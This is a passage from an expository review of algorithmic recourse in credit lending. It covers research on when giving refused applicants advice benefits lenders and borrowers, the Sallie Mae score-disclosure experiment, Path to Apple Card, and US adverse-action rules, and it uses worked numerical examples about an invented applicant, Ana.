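Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse isn't reliably beneficial and that researchers should rethink it. But counting mistakes is a poor way to measure what a lender gains. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1, a default loses it 1, and a refusal earns nothing. Suppose also that each point of Ana's score adds 0.1 to her chance of repaying, so that her chance is 0.1 now, 0.5 at the threshold, and 0.7 if she pays her cards down to 20%.

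| What Ana does | True chance of repaying | Decision | Expected error | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | Refusal | 0.1 | 0 |
| Improves to the threshold | 0.5 | Approval | 0.5 | 0 |
| Improves by two more points | 0.7 | Approval | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Games her way to the threshold | 0.1 | Approval | 0.9 | −0.8 |

If Ana improves to the threshold, the expected error rises fivefold, as the proof implies, but the lender loses nothing. If she improves by two more points, the error is still three times what it was when the lender refused her, but the lender expects to earn 0.4. The lender loses money only if she games the score instead of improving.

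In this example, error always equals the chance of repaying minus the profit. A lender that could see the future would lend to Ana only if she was going to repay, so its average profit would equal her chance of repaying. The error is the gap between that profit and the real lender's. When Ana becomes more likely to repay, the ideal profit rises, so the gap can grow even if the real lender earns no less than before.

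Real lenders usually lose much more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan. Suppose a default loses 9 instead of 1, while a repaid loan still earns 1. The lender then needs a 90% chance of repayment to break even, so it refuses someone with an 80% chance, and that refusal has an 80% chance of being a mistake. If that person improves to 90% and gets the loan, the chance of a mistake falls to 10%, but the expected profit is still 0. So the error rate can fall as well as rise while expected profit stays the same. If the lender counted each wrong approval as nine mistakes, the expected total would rise instead, from 0.8 to 0.9, with expected profit still at 0.

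The partial improvement described earlier matters more to the lender. If only half of Ana's apparent improvement is real, her true chance at the threshold is 0.3, and the lender expects to lose 0.4. To break even, it would have to ask her for 9 points, which means paying off her cards completely.

The rise in defaults also matters to applicants. People with a 0.1 chance of repaying couldn't default while the lender was refusing them. If they all improve to 0.5 and borrow, half of them will default, and Fokkema and colleagues count this as harm to the borrower as well as the lender. They don't analyse the case where the two sides have different losses, which they say might lead to different conclusions.

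### Raising the threshold to cancel out the advice

A lender that expects people to act on its advice can adjust its model beforehand. Suppose Ana's lender knows that refused applicants will gain up to 4 points, but no more, if that gets them approved, so it raises its threshold from 5 to 9. Everyone who starts with at least 5 points can still get a loan, but those with fewer than 9 must first gain the points they lack. Ana could reach only 5, so she doesn't try. The lender approves exactly the people it would have approved without offering recourse.

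Fokkema and colleagues prove that if applicants don't actually become more likely to repay, the lowest error rate the lender can achieve in this way is the same as without recourse. Applicants make the changes and the lender runs the scheme, but neither gains anything. If applicants do become more likely to repay, the error rate generally falls below its old level, because the lender approves the same people after they have become better risks. With the invented numbers above, someone who starts with 6 points goes from a 0.6 chance of repaying to 0.9, and the lender's expected profit on that loan rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

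This is the only setting in which the proofs show a benefit from recourse, and it doesn't help anyone the lender would otherwise have refused. The people who do the extra work would have got the loan anyway, although they do become less likely to default.

The lender would need to know how much people will do to get approved, and a competitor could win over the applicant with 6 points by approving them immediately. But a promise to honour advice, which protects Ana from later changes, wouldn't stop the lender from raising its threshold, because it does so before it advises anyone.

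### Recommending only what raises the chance of success

König and colleagues change the advice instead of the threshold. Their method, improvement-focused causal recourse, looks for the easiest action that is likely enough to bring about the good outcome itself, not just approval:

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(Y'=1\mid do(a),\,x\big)\ \ge\ \bar\gamma$$

$Y'$ is the outcome after the action, where 1 means, for example, that the applicant repays the loan. $do(a)$ means that the applicant intervenes to change the features, as in a structural causal model, and $\bar\gamma$ is the required confidence, such as 95%. Acting on a symptom can't raise the probability that $Y'=1$, so the method recommends changing only causes of the outcome.

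This also keeps the lender's model accurate. For example, if more people get vaccinated, vaccinated people without symptoms are still infected as often as before, so the old predictions hold. If more people take cough drops, the infection rate among people without symptoms changes. The argument requires that no hidden factor affects both a feature and the outcome.

An accurate model lets König and colleagues turn a chance of improvement into a chance of approval. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that people in a group succeed after the action, $t$ the model's approval threshold, and $\eta$ the share it approves. The model's scores for the group average $\gamma$. People it refuses score at most $t$ and people it approves score at most 1, so $\gamma \le \eta + (1-\eta)\,t$, which rearranges to

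$$\eta\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma-t}{1-t}$$

With 95% confidence and a threshold of 0.5, the model is guaranteed to approve at least 90% of the group. With 75% confidence, the guaranteed minimum drops to 50%. Advice that draws on everything in one person's file needs a special model for the second application that also uses the original file and the action taken. But in the experiments, the ordinary model approved these people about as often.

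König and colleagues tested their method on simulated data whose true equations they knew, with 200 people in each of ten runs. The table compares their method with the 2017 type of counterfactual explanation and with Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse. Both causal methods aimed for 95% confidence. The column for other models shows how often models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data, also approved the person.

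| Data | Advice | Improved | Approved | Approved by other models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, all features are causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Causal | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Causal | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
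| Covid screening | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Causal | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

For the programming data, a model predicts whether job applicants have senior-level skills, partly from their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The usual methods recommended improving their GitHub profiles, for example by posting more changes to their code. The new method recommended getting a degree or more experience. Its advice cost about 100 times as much to follow as the causal advice, although the ratio depends on prices the researchers chose.

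Only about half of the people who followed the usual advice improved, even on the artificial data, where gaming is impossible. This fits the proof by Fokkema and colleagues, because advice that aims only for approval leaves people near the decision boundary, where the chance of success is about 50%.

König and colleagues argue that improvement is better for applicants too, because any accurate model will detect it, whereas a different model may still reject someone who gamed the first one. The programming results support this, but on the Covid data the other models approved nearly everyone who had gamed. König and colleagues also say that a decision-maker who guarantees approval after gaming has made "a binding commitment to misclassification". That strengthens the case for promising to honour advice only when it leads to real improvement. They add that gaming may be justified when a model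 serves a morally questionable purpose.

The experiments assume correct causal knowledge, which lenders rarely have. The method also depends on the accuracy of the lender's model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), by a team that includes König and Fokkema, notes that improvement-focused advice reverses the decision with high probability when the model is accurate. An inaccurate model may still refuse someone who has really improved.

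A lender that doesn't know which features cause repayment could try to catch gaming instead. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) simulates institutions and users who adjust their behaviour over time. Some institutions offer recourse and check for gaming, while others judge users imperfectly and offer no recourse. In most runs, users ended up improving. But when nearly all institutions judged imperfectly and offered no recourse, the weaker users went back to gaming, because it took less effort and still got them accepted.

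### Retraining until the model settles

If many people game, the lender will eventually retrain its model and the old advice will stop working. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, look for a model that avoids this cycle. Their example of gaming is opening dummy credit-card accounts to raise a credit score. They assume that everyone takes the action that best balances a higher score against effort:

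$$a^*=\frac{\kappa}{2}\,C^{-1}G_x\,w$$

The model's weights are $w$, the matrix $C$ contains the costs of changing each feature, and $G_x$ describes how a change in one feature spreads to others. A larger $\kappa$ means that people respond more strongly. The matrix $G_y$ gives the effect of each action on the true outcome, so an action that raises the score without changing that outcome is gaming. The lender retrains on the changed data, people respond to the new model, and the cycle repeats until retraining returns the same model, which Avasarala and colleagues call stable.

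They prove that the process settles if people respond weakly enough. For their two datasets, the proof covers only values of $\kappa$ below about 0.00000001, which means almost no response. But in their experiments, full retraining settled for every value they tried on Taiwanese credit-card data, and on simulated loan data it failed to settle only at 5 and above. When people responded, the stable model predicted outcomes better than one trained as if nobody would, and its advantage grew as the responses got stronger.

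Avasarala and colleagues conclude that taking causes into account reduces the incentive to game. The experiments support this only indirectly, because they measure prediction error and not how much people gamed or whether more of them repaid. The outcomes were also artificial, coming from a formula for the loans and from a fitted model's predictions for the credit cards. The researchers also assumed they knew the causal graph.

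The model of behaviour is also very simple. The applicant's own features don't appear in the formula for $a^*$, so Ana and someone with a perfect file would get the same advice. If everyone's features and outcomes shift by the same amount, a lender whose score includes a constant, like the −5 in Ana's lender's formula, could offset the shift by changing only that constant, which would amount to moving its threshold. The lender's model in the paper has no constant, so retraining has to adjust the weights, and this may cause some of the feedback in the experiments.

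### What borrowers did when they could see their scores

Simulations can't show whether real people respond to feedback by improving. The closest field evidence comes from *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021), which reports an experiment with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. In 2015 Sallie Mae began showing customers their FICO score, a widely used credit score, on its website, along with two "reason codes" that named the main factors behind it. About 90% of the borrowers, chosen at random, got quarterly emails telling them they could see their score. The rest got no emails but could still look it up.

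A year later, 17.5% of the borrowers who got no emails had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. Among those who got emails, the share was 0.7 percentage points lower and the average FICO score was 0.7 points higher. These effects are small partly because the emails raised the share of people who looked at their score by only about 8 percentage points. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, then looking made a late payment 9 percentage points less likely and raised the score by 8.2 points.

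The drop in late payments looks more like improvement than gaming, because lenders want the score to predict whether people pay on time. The drop was largest, at 3.2 percentage points, among people with scores between 600 and 638. It was much smaller among those with the lowest scores, who were more likely to be over 90 days behind already.

The feedback probably didn't work mainly by telling people what to do, because late payments also fell among borrowers whose reason codes didn't suggest anything they could change. Homonoff and colleagues suggest that seeing the score corrected people's overconfidence. In a follow-up survey, borrowers who got emails were less likely to overestimate their own score, but no better at identifying good credit habits. Only 3,511 people answered the survey, so it is weaker evidence than the credit records.

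The effect on late payments peaked after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, although the gain in FICO scores mostly lasted. A lender that approves a five-year loan because of a recent improvement therefore can't assume the improvement will last as long as the loan.

Unlike Ana, these borrowers already had loans, were 25 on average, and had not been refused or given a list of changes that would reverse a decision. The emails also had no significant effect on credit utilisation, the feature that Ana would have to change under option A. Homonoff and colleagues had only credit records, so they couldn't rule out that people concentrated on what affects the score and neglected the rest of their finances, such as their savings. If a borrower paid a card bill on time with money from a relative, the records would show only that the payment wasn't late.

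## When offering recourse pays the decision-maker

Unlike the Sallie Mae borrowers, who already had their loans when they saw their scores, people offered Path to Apple Card have just had their applications refused. Apple says that Goldman Sachs, which issues its credit card in the United States, may invite a refused applicant to join if it thinks the person could qualify after completing certain steps. These include making every required payment on time, cutting card and personal-loan debt to a target set for that person, and settling overdue balances. Olckers and Walsh (2026), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, quote an applicant who had to pay off a closed card account and cut card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. The programme can run for at most four months, according to iMore's *Apple launches 'Path to Apple Card' program to approve more customers*.

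Anyone who completes the steps gets an invitation to reapply within 14 days. After that, the bank may go back to its standard criteria. This resembles the promise that Ana's lender could make, but it is weaker, because the bank can still refuse the card if the applicant's income drops or monthly payments rise.

In January 2024, Apple (2024) reported that over 200,000 people had got the card after joining the programme and following its steps. They made up less than 2% of its more than 12 million cardholders at the time. Apple didn't say how many people had enrolled, how many had dropped out, or how well the 200,000 went on to repay. Some of them might have got the card anyway by waiting and reapplying.

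Goldman Sachs made substantial losses on the card, according to PPC Land's *JPMorgan Chase takes over Apple Card in $2.2 billion banking shift* (2026). Those losses cover the whole card business, and customers who came through the programme may have repaid better or worse than others. To find out whether the programme was profitable, the bank could have invited a random group of eligible applicants, as Sallie Mae did with its emails, and compared its profits from that group with its profits from the eligible applicants it didn't invite.

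The programme still exists, since Apple's guide to how the bank evaluates applications directs refused applicants to it. Chase is due to replace Goldman Sachs around the start of 2028. Apple says people can still apply for the card in the meantime, but its answers to questions about the change don't mention Path to Apple Card, so it is unclear whether Chase will keep the programme.

### What each choice is worth to the lender

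Olckers and Walsh use a simple model to work out when a lender would make this kind of offer. The lender doesn't know whether an applicant will be profitable, but it estimates the probability, $p$, from the applicant's score. It earns $a_H$ if it accepts a profitable applicant, loses $a_L$ if it accepts an unprofitable one, and earns nothing if it refuses. It can also set a requirement of difficulty $r$, such as a reduction in debt, and accept anyone who meets it. The expected payoffs are:

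$$\text{accept: }\; p\,a_H-(1-p)\,a_L\qquad\qquad \text{refuse: }\; 0$$

$$\text{offer recourse: }\; p\,q_H\,(a_H+\delta r)+(1-p)\,q_L\,(\delta r-a_L)$$

Here $q_H$ is the chance that a profitable applicant will meet the requirement, and $q_L$ is the chance that an unprofitable one will. Both fall as the requirement gets harder. Each unit of difficulty adds $\delta$ to the lender's profit from an applicant who meets the requirement, for example because a person with less debt is less likely to default.

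The model assumes that profitable applicants find the requirement no harder, on average, than unprofitable ones. The lender can therefore gain from an offer in two ways. Applicants who meet the requirement become better customers, and those who give up are more likely to be people the lender would have lost money on.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's moral argument implies that everyone should have recourse. To see when a lender would choose to offer it to everyone, consider an applicant it knows to be unprofitable. Then $p$ is zero, and the payoff from an offer is $q_L(\delta r-a_L)$. Olckers and Walsh show that the lender never refuses anyone outright if it can keep this from being negative, which is possible under either of two conditions:

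- **Compensation.** Some requirement improves applicants so much that the lender breaks even on an unprofitable one who meets it, so $r\ge a_L/\delta$.
- **Screening.** Some requirement is so demanding that no unprofitable applicant would ever meet it, so $q_L=0$.

With the numbers used earlier for Ana, the first condition can be hard to meet. If a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 1, and each point of real improvement adds 0.1 to the chance of repaying, a point is worth 0.2 to the lender. Lending to someone who would otherwise be certain to default then breaks even after five points of improvement. If a default loses 9, a point is worth 1 and breaking even takes nine points. If only half of each point is real improvement, it takes 18, but Ana can gain at most 11 in a year.

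The second condition removes refusals only formally, because unprofitable applicants get offers they never find worth accepting. Olckers and Walsh point out that making everybody an offer doesn't give everybody a chance of approval.

### From one cutoff to two

If neither condition holds, and the lender would rather accept an applicant who is certain to be profitable than set a requirement, its best policy is a threshold rule. Under this rule, the lender refuses applicants with low scores, offers recourse to those in the middle, and accepts those with high scores.

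In Olckers and Walsh's example, a lender gains 1 from a profitable applicant and loses 1.5 on an unprofitable one. Acceptance is worth 5 to the applicant. Meeting a requirement of $r$ costs a profitable applicant $r$ and an unprofitable one $1.2r$, plus a random amount between 0 and 10 that depends on personal circumstances. Each unit of the requirement is worth 0.15 to the lender, and the requirement can't exceed 2.8. It would have to be 10 to compensate the lender for accepting an unprofitable applicant and about 4.2 to screen out all unprofitable applicants, so neither is possible.

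Without recourse, the lender accepts anyone with at least a 0.6 chance of being profitable, because at 0.6 the expected gain (0.6 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 1.5). With recourse, it refuses applicants below 0.362, offers recourse to those from 0.362 up to 0.661, and accepts those at 0.661 or above.

Take an applicant with a 0.5 chance of being profitable. The lender sets the hardest requirement it can, 2.8. If the applicant is profitable, meeting it leaves 5 − 2.8 = 2.2 to cover the random cost, so there is a 22% chance of going through with it. If not, the chance is 16.4%. The lender earns 1 + 0.42 = 1.42 on a profitable applicant who succeeds and loses 1.5 − 0.42 = 1.08 on an unprofitable one. Its expected payoff is

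$$0.5\times0.22\times1.42-0.5\times0.164\times1.08\approx0.07$$

This is a small gain, but it beats the zero from a refusal. The same calculation for four applicants gives the following results.

| Chance of being profitable | Lender's payoff from accepting | Lender's payoff from its best offer | Decision without recourse | Decision with recourse | Applicant's chance of approval with recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
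| 0.30 | −0.75 | −0.03 | Refuse | Refuse | 0% |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.07 | Refuse | Offer recourse | 19% |
| 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.14 | Accept | Offer recourse | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.18 | Accept | Accept | 100% |

The lender gains from the offers to both of the middle applicants. The applicant at 0.50 also gains, because a 19% chance of approval is better than none. The applicant at 0.64 would have got the loan without doing anything and now has to earn it, with only a 25% chance of success. After the cost of meeting the requirement is subtracted, the first applicant gains 0.19 on average and the second loses 4.69, so it would take about 25 applicants like the first to make up for one like the second.

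That ratio depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Few people meet the requirement in this example because the random cost can be twice what acceptance is worth to them. Olckers and Walsh prove in general that, among people with an offer, all those who would otherwise have been refused gain and all those who would otherwise have been accepted lose. Fokkema and colleagues' lender puts a similar burden on people it would otherwise have approved, because it raises its threshold when it expects people to follow its advice.

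Evaluating only refused applicants would miss these losses. Apple invites only refused applicants, but an outsider can't tell whether the bank would have approved some of them if the programme hadn't existed.

Changes that seem to favour recourse can also hurt applicants. If meeting the requirement improves people more, the lender offers recourse to some applicants it used to refuse, but also to some it used to accept outright. It may even ask more of some applicants. In the example, an increase in $\delta$ leads the lender to ease the requirement for an applicant at 0.60 and tighten it for one at 0.65. If the improvement is valuable enough, the lender sets a requirement even for applicants it knows to be profitable, and accepts nobody outright.

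A larger loss from unprofitable customers raises both cutoffs. Fewer refused people then get an offer, and people need a higher score to be accepted without one. Real lenders usually lose much more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan, so they may have less reason to help refused applicants than the example suggests.

### When applicants can go to another lender

In an earlier version of the paper, Olckers and Walsh (2023) assumed that recourse couldn't change whether an applicant was profitable and could only help separate profitable applicants from unprofitable ones. A profitable applicant completed the process with probability $u$, and an unprofitable one with probability $m$, which measured how easy the process was to manipulate. The lender gained 1 from a profitable customer and lost 1 on an unprofitable one, so if an applicant was profitable with probability $p$, the expected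 payoff from an offer was $pu-(1-p)m$.

If a profitable applicant continues with probability $u=0.5$ and manipulation succeeds with probability $m=0.2$, the lender offers recourse to applicants whose chance of being profitable is between 0.29 and 0.62. Without recourse, it would accept anyone above 0.5. If $m \ge u$, it never offers recourse.

This version also suggests that offers will become rarer as lenders' predictions improve. Olckers and Walsh applied their rule to 250 people in the German credit data and then made the predictions progressively more certain. The number of offers fell from 94 to 59 and then to 31, because fewer people had predictions in the uncertain middle range. This matters less if recourse improves applicants enough, since an offer can then pay even when the lender is sure about them.

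The model also has a version with two lenders, which make the same predictions and decide at the same time. Applicants prefer acceptance to recourse and recourse to refusal, and they choose at random between equal responses. If an applicant has a 0.6 chance of being profitable, a single lender expects to earn 0.20 by accepting and 0.22 by offering recourse, so it offers recourse. If two lenders both offer recourse, each expects to earn 0.11. But either could expect 0.20 by accepting instead, because the applicant would then certainly choose that lender. Both therefore accept, and each expects to earn 0.10.

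Competition lowers the point above which acceptance is certain from 0.62 to 0.55. Between 0.5 and 0.55, it is stable for both lenders to accept or for both to offer recourse, since neither gains by switching alone. Competition in this model therefore protects people who would have been accepted anyway, but the range of people who get refused stays the same.

In the 2026 version, Olckers and Walsh dropped the analysis of competition and left its effect an open question. The earlier result may not carry over, because applicants in the newer model become more valuable by meeting the requirement. If Ana pays down her cards on her lender's advice, another lender can see her better credit record and approve her first, so the rival would benefit from the first lender's advice. On the other hand, a lender might make more offers to refused applicants if they would otherwise go elsewhere.

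### When applicants share the advice

Olckers and Walsh assume that advice to one applicant has no effect on the others. In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) study what happens when applicants share their advice. Suppose Ana posts on a forum that her lender will approve someone with her income, her time in the job and 40% utilisation. Other refused applicants could then claim this profile on their own applications without actually having it.

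In their model, the lender sees only what applicants report. Each profile that the lender approves or recommends becomes public with a fixed probability. A refused applicant then follows the lender's advice or copies a public profile, whichever takes less effort, but does nothing if both would take more effort than approval is worth.

The lender earns 1 from each approved person who repays and loses 1 from each who defaults, so approving someone whose true chance of repaying is $P$ adds $2P-1$ to its expected utility. If the model is better than guessing, people who follow the advice end up with a $P$ of at least one half, so approving them doesn't reduce the lender's utility. Approving copiers does reduce it, because their $P$ is unchanged and still below one half.

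With the numbers used earlier, the lender gains 0.4 if Ana improves to a 0.7 chance of repaying, and nothing if she only reaches the threshold. A copier whose chance is still 0.1 costs the lender 0.8, which cancels out the gain from two people who improve to 0.7. If people stop at the threshold, a single copier makes the advice unprofitable. Advice that aims only for the threshold is also easier to exploit, because a profile that just qualifies takes less lying to imitate than a much better one.

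The lender therefore chooses whose advice to release to maximize its earnings. Chen and colleagues simulated this with models that predict whether law students will pass the bar exam at the first attempt, whether people in census records earn more than $50,000, and whether borrowers in German credit data will repay. They ran each test 100 times with random costs for improving and copying, and made each profile public with a probability of 0.7.

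In general, as the lender advised more refused applicants, a smaller share of them followed the advice and a larger share copied someone else. The researchers conclude that a lender will often withhold advice from most or all refused applicants. This makes it harder to gain approval honestly, because applicants have to work towards profiles that are public, which may be further away than the nearest one that would qualify.

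In the simulations, withholding advice generally hurt other students more than white students, women more than men, and older borrowers more than younger ones. Chen and colleagues add up the extra effort over everyone refused in a group instead of averaging it, so a large gap doesn't show that a typical member of one group has to do more. In their proof for a single feature, the gap comes entirely from the difference in how many refused people each group has.

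Whether a lender has reason to withhold advice depends largely on how easily it can check what applicants tell it. A bank can usually get Ana's card balances from a credit bureau, so she can't just report someone else's 40%. Income may be easier to exaggerate, and Apple says Goldman Sachs uses the figure applicants report. The main steps in Path to Apple Card concern payments and debts, which the bank can track through monthly credit reviews. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bank may limit its advice to people whose features are harder to fake.

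### Subsidies and audits

One remedy is to make honest improvement easier. Suppose approval is worth 10 units of effort to Ana, paying her cards down to 40% takes 4, and faking that figure takes 2.5, including forging statements. She would fake it because that takes less effort. A subsidy that covers a share $\alpha$ of the effort of improving would reduce it to $4(1-\alpha)$ units, so she would improve instead if the subsidy covered more than 37.5%.

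Chen and colleagues prove that, for a given set of public profiles, a larger subsidy never reduces the share of people who improve. In their experiments, nearly everyone improved as the subsidy approached the full cost. Under some conditions on the costs, larger subsidies also increase the lender's utility.

Small subsidies can widen the gap between groups. Suppose another applicant has the same cost of faking as Ana but needs 8 units to improve. A 40% subsidy lowers Ana's cost of improving to 2.4 units, which is enough to stop her from faking. The other applicant would still have to spend 4.8 units and would go on faking unless the subsidy were nearly 70%. If most people in a disadvantaged group are like the second applicant, a small subsidy mainly helps the group that could already improve more easily. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that small subsidies widened the gaps and larger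 ones reduced them.

The theorems count only the applicants' share of the cost, so the cost of their effort seems to disappear as the subsidy grows, even though someone else is paying it. Chen and colleagues suggest that governments or other third parties could fund the subsidy, but leave open how to weigh the expense against the benefits. The lender might pay for cheap help itself, such as free lessons in managing money, if the extra profit covered the cost.

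The other remedy is to make faking more expensive. In *Incentivizing Recourse Through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell and colleagues (2023) study a lender that advises every refused applicant and audits some of their claims, and they also consider subsidies. If Ana's lender checked 10% of approved applications, cancelled the loans of those who had lied and fined them 10 units, faking would cost her an average of 2.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.5 units. Paying down her cards would then be the better choice.

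The applicant who needs 8 units to improve would still fake, unless the fine rose above 45. Audits therefore have the same weakness as small subsidies, and fines that large would ruin honest people whom the lender wrongly accused. Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies for this reason, and because subsidies don't require the lender to verify anything. They also warn that a lender that controls the audits and subsidies will put its own profits first.

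Checking seems the better starting point for a bank with access to credit reports, since the bank can verify the balance directly without relying on heavy fines. Subsidies make more sense when applicants are honest but can't afford to improve. Neither checking nor subsidies would stop Ana from borrowing the money from her brother, because her reported balance would be correct.

### Telling applicants only part of the rule

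Lenders often keep their scoring formulas secret, so applicants have to guess what will help. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies a middle ground between full disclosure and secrecy, in which the lender recommends an action to each applicant without revealing the rule. Before training its model, the lender publicly commits to a policy for choosing these recommendations, so applicants know how much they can infer about the rule from the one they receive.

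An invented example shows why a lender might prefer this. Ana knows that paying her cards down to 40% will get her the loan, which is worth 10 units to her, and that doing so will cost her 4. Paying them down to 60% would cost only 2, and from what she knows about lenders, she thinks there is a 90% chance that this would be enough. The lender wants her to pay off as much as possible.

1. If the lender keeps the rule secret, Ana expects 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7 from aiming for 60% and 10 − 4 = 6 from aiming for 40%. She aims for 60%.
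2. If the lender reveals the rule, she aims for 40% only when she has to, which is 10 times in 100.
3. Suppose instead that the lender commits to recommending 40% in all 10 of the cases where it is necessary and in 40 of the 90 where it isn't, and to recommending 60% in the other 50. When Ana hears "40%", there is an 80% chance that 60% would have been enough. Aiming for 60% anyway would be worth 10 × 0.8 − 2 = 6 to her, the same as following the advice, so she has no reason to ignore it.

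Ana then pays down to 40% in 50 cases out of 100, compared with 10 under full disclosure and none under secrecy. Harris and colleagues prove that the best policy of this kind leaves neither side worse off in expectation and can leave the lender much better off. In tests partly based on the home equity data, the policy did significantly better than full disclosure or secrecy across a wide range of cases.

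The guarantee holds for the applicant only in comparison with secrecy. In the example, Ana's average benefit is 7 whether the lender uses the policy or tells her nothing, so all of the gain from the policy goes to the lender. She would get 7.8 if the lender told her the rule. Under the policy, she also often makes more effort than she needs to, although the extra effort protects her if the threshold rises before she returns and may make her a better risk.

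The scheme requires applicants to understand the policy and to trust that the lender will keep to it. Ana would have to know that the lender sometimes asks for more than is necessary, and to work out the odds. Few people are likely to do that. If she took the advice as the lender's actual requirement, the lender could ask for 40% every time, and nothing in the theory would prevent this.

Secrecy can also hurt lenders. Harris and colleagues describe earlier work by Ghalme and colleagues, who compared a model's errors when applicants know the rule with its errors when they have to estimate it. They found that small mistakes in applicants' estimates can make the model much less accurate, and argued that this gives decision-makers a reason to be fully transparent. Comparison with Chen and colleagues' result suggests that the effect of transparency on lenders depends largely on what applicants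 do with the information, and that lenders gain from telling them more if they use it to improve.

### Lenders and applicants that keep adjusting

So far, the lender has chosen only once. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* simulates lenders and applicants who repeatedly adopt whatever has been working best. A repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default loses it 50. Moderate lenders accept good applicants as they are but can't detect faking. Strict lenders turn away fakers, along with good applicants who don't make an extra effort to look better.

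When half of the applicants were good and no lender offered recourse, every starting point ended with all the lenders being strict, the good applicants making unnecessary improvements, and the weak ones faking and being refused. From most starting points, the weak applicants improved when strict lenders offered recourse, but the good ones still had to make the extra effort, like the applicant at 0.64 in Olckers and Walsh's example.

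From other starting points, the populations cycled. When most lenders were moderate, weak applicants began to fake. This made strict lenders more successful, and as their numbers grew, applicants went back to improving. Lenders then relaxed again, because strict ones were losing good customers. These cycles were better for good applicants, who didn't have to make any extra effort.

Adapting faster didn't protect lenders from faking. In one test without recourse, 85% of applicants were good and a repaid loan earned the lender 20 instead of 10. When lenders adjusted five times as fast as applicants, the proportion of starting points that left every lender moderate and open to faking rose from 30% to 52%. The effect was similar with recourse. Lenders that quickly relax their rules when applicants seem honest give them a reason to start faking.

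The simulation includes many lenders, but it doesn't settle the question of competition that Olckers and Walsh left open. Its lenders compete only in that successful strategies spread. A good applicant refused by a strict lender can't go to a moderate one, as they can in the 2023 model, where that option protects applicants.

### When both sides gain

A lender has most to gain from advising refused applicants it is unsure about or expects to improve a great deal, but only if the advice takes them past the threshold. If Ana improves to a 0.7 chance of repaying, the lender gains 0.4 when it has money for another loan, but only 0.2 when she displaces someone with a 0.6 chance. A lender that can make only a limited number of loans, the case Jabbari studies, therefore has less reason to advise applicants.

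Applicants are most likely to gain when the lender makes offers only to people it would otherwise have refused. A lender or regulator can check this by measuring whether the share of applicants accepted outright at each score falls after a recourse programme begins. If it does, and neither the model nor the mix of applicants has changed, some people are having to meet conditions for a loan they would previously have got outright. Competition between lenders may prevent this if applicants can easily compare offers, but it also makes it harder for a lender to keep the customers it has helped.

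Advice is also safer to give if the lender can verify the recommended changes from independent records, because applicants can then share it without helping others to lie. Path to Apple Card meets this condition well, and the bank invites only people it thinks could qualify. But without repayment figures, nobody outside the bank can tell whether it gained from the programme. It is also unclear whether the programme reaches the people least able to afford the steps, who would need a subsidy as well as a list of what to do.

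Even under good conditions, a lender that cares only about profit has no reason to help everyone. Ana might get an offer if her lender believed that paying down her cards would make her much more likely to repay. Ben can't reach the threshold within a year, so the lender would earn nothing by telling him why.

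## What refused applicants are told in law and in practice

In the United States, Ben's lender has to tell him why it refused him, even if it earns nothing by doing so. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, lenders must notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, its adverse action notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. Stating only that the applicant's score was too low isn't specific enough.

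If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the credit score it used, the name of the credit bureau and the applicant's right to a free copy of the report. That would help Ana if her report still showed an old card balance, because she could dispute it. But neither law requires a lender to have a person reconsider the refusal, to state what values would have led to approval, or to offer a way to get approved. Path to Apple Card voluntarily offers applicants a way to get approved.

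### True reasons that don't help

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons. For example, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and name the features with the largest shortfalls. Here are Ana's figures, using invented averages.

| Feature | Ana's points | Average of people who just passed | Ana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
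|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Credit-card utilisation | −8 | −6 | 2 | −5 | 3 |
| Time in current job | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Past default | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | none |

A lender that gives two reasons would list "time in job" and "card utilisation" if it compared the applicant with people who barely passed, and "income" and "card utilisation" if it compared the applicant with everyone who applied. Either notice would be true and would satisfy the rule.

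Neither tells Ana what would be enough. If she pays her cards down to 50%, she has acted on a true reason, but she scores 4 and the lender refuses her again. If she stays in her job for another year instead, she scores 2, and if she gets a $10,000 raise, she scores 3. The commentary also allows the lender to give a reason without its direction, such as "length of residence" when the applicant has lived somewhere for too short a time. It advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

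Ben's notice would probably list his past default first. That would be accurate too, but the lender doesn't have to tell him that nothing he can do within a year would make up for it.

### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on lenders that use complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the view that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even if a model makes those reasons hard to identify. The CFPB (2023) then concluded that lenders could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons accurately described the refusal.

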